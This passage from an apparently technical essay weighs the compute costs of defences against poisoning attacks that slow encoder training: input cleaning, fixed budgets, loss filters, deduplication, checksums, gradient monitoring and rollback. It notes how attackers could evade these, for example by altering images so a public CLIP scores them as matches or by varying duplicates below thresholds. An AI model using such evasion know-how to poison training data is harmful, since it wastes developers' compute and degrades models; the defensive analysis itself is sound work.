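ChatGPT's corrections worked, but they used far more computation than they saved. Correcting a 32-token sentence saves four layers of this encoder, or about 1.8 GFLOPs. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so even a model with a billion parameters would need about 128 GFLOPs to read the sentence and write a corrected version. That is about 70 times what the correction saves. If 1% of requests were attacks, cleaning every request would use about 7,000 times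 the break-even amount. To break even, the cleaning model could have at most about 140,000 parameters, too few to correct grammar well.

Coalson and colleagues don't report what cleaning does to ordinary text. Rewriting could be harmful in content moderation, where the encoder has to see the words the user posted. An attacker could also target the cleaning model itself. It generates text, so an input that makes it write at length would waste far more compute than the encoder could. Simple spelling and grammar rules would use little compute, but the Grammarly results suggest they would miss most of the problem.

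### Fixed budgets and filters for pre-training

A fixed budget of steps is the only certain limit on computation in a pre-training run. If poisoned data slows learning, the encoder's users get a worse model, but the run doesn't use more computation. A developer can allow a small extension, such as 10% of the planned steps, which caps the amplification factor at 1.1. The attack can still increase total computation if the developer is unhappy with the model and starts a second run.

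Defenders can try to filter poisoned examples out of the training data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports that discarding high-loss samples removed many poisoned examples along with a moderate amount of ordinary data, but the attack it studied was meant to cause wrong outputs rather than slow training.

A loss filter might also easily find Chen and Li's hard pictures, which slowed image classifiers. The attack pushes the probability of the correct class towards 15%, which gives a loss of about 1.9, compared with about 0.1 for a picture that the classifier recognises with 90% confidence. The filter only works if the same pictures also have a high loss on the defender's network, and it needs labels, which contrastive pre-training lacks. It may also discard rare but useful samples.

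Filtering also takes computation. Training on a sample takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring every sample once with a network as large as the encoder takes about a third as much as one pass of training. CLIP went through its data about 32 times, so such a filter would have added about 1% to its training computation. The table compares the computation needed for filtering with the extra training steps that a perfect filter could avoid, using the earlier estimates for useless and high-variance poison.

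| Poison | Extra steps avoided | Worth filtering with 32 passes (cost 1%)? | Worth filtering with one pass (cost 33%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of the data, useless | 0.01% | No | No |
| 0.01%, with 100 times the normal variance | Up to 1% | About even | No |
| 10%, useless | 11% | Yes | No |
| 1%, with 100 times the normal variance | Up to 94% | Yes, unless batches are very large | Yes, if batches are small |

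A network one-tenth the size would reduce the two overheads to about 0.1% and 3%, but it might also catch less. The savings apply only if the developer trains until the encoder reaches a target quality.

Many developers have reason to filter their data anyway because filtering improves the encoder, as filtering out poorly matched image-text pairs did for Evans and colleagues. Such a filter also protects against random captions at no extra cost. The attacker would respond by altering each image until a public copy of CLIP scores it as a good match for its caption.

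### Deduplication and checksums

Removing near-duplicates can save more computation than it uses. In Evans and colleagues' results for LAION-440M, it saved about 4 billion training examples. Encoding all 440 million pairs once, with an encoder of the same size, would take as much computation as training on about 147 million examples, which is under 4% of the saving, not counting the search for similar vectors. These were ordinary duplicates from the web, but an attacker could alter copies just enough to fall below the similarity threshold. Copies that differ more also interfere less with each other in contrastive training, however.

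A checksum is a better defense against expired domains than any learned filter. If a dataset stores a checksum with each image's address, the developer can discard every image that has changed since. Checking an image this way takes far less computation than encoding it. However, the check also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed, and it doesn't help if the attacker's image was already there when the dataset's creators recorded the checksum.

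### Monitoring and rollback

Developers already compute the loss at every training step. Computing the norm (length) of the batch gradient adds about two operations per parameter, while training uses about six per parameter for every token in the batch. With a million tokens per batch, this adds less than a millionth to the total computation.

These readings can reveal a sudden disturbance but not a steady slowdown. If 1% of every batch is poison, the loss falls slightly more slowly, and the developer can't tell how fast it should have fallen without a clean run for comparison. Poisons that give a contrastive encoder something easy to learn even lower the loss. Regular tests on a small, trusted dataset would expose the damage from such poison, but not a 1% delay.

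Limiting each sample's gradient would be a stronger defense than watching the average. In the gradient-noise example, 1% of the samples had gradients about ten times as long as usual and doubled the noise scale. If the developer capped every gradient at twice the usual length, the same samples would raise the noise scale by only about 5%. The cap would also reduce what the encoder learns from rare but legitimate samples with long gradients. Computing a separate gradient for each sample takes extra time and memory, and it is awkward in contrastive learning, where each sample's loss depends on the rest of the batch.

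The time needed to roll back after a loss spike and skip the batches around it depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, saving a checkpoint takes as long as two steps, and the developer notices each spike immediately.

| Checkpoint interval | Time spent saving | Average loss per spike | Total with no spikes | Total with 20 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
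| Every 1,000 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 2,000 steps | 50 steps | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Saving checkpoints frequently is worthwhile once the run has more than four spikes. A spike can destroy more work than this estimate assumes, because the developer may notice it late or have to return to a checkpoint from well before it.

The developers of PaLM used rollback against spikes that nobody is known to have caused on purpose. Deduplication and the filter for mismatched pairs were likewise applied to ordinary web data, and the loss filter was used against an attacker who wanted wrong outputs. None of these results measures protection against someone trying to slow training. Skipping data works less well against such an attacker than against accidental spikes when a run makes many passes, because a skipped sample returns in the next pass unless the developer removes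 it for good. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, finding the one to remove may take longer than the training steps lost to it.
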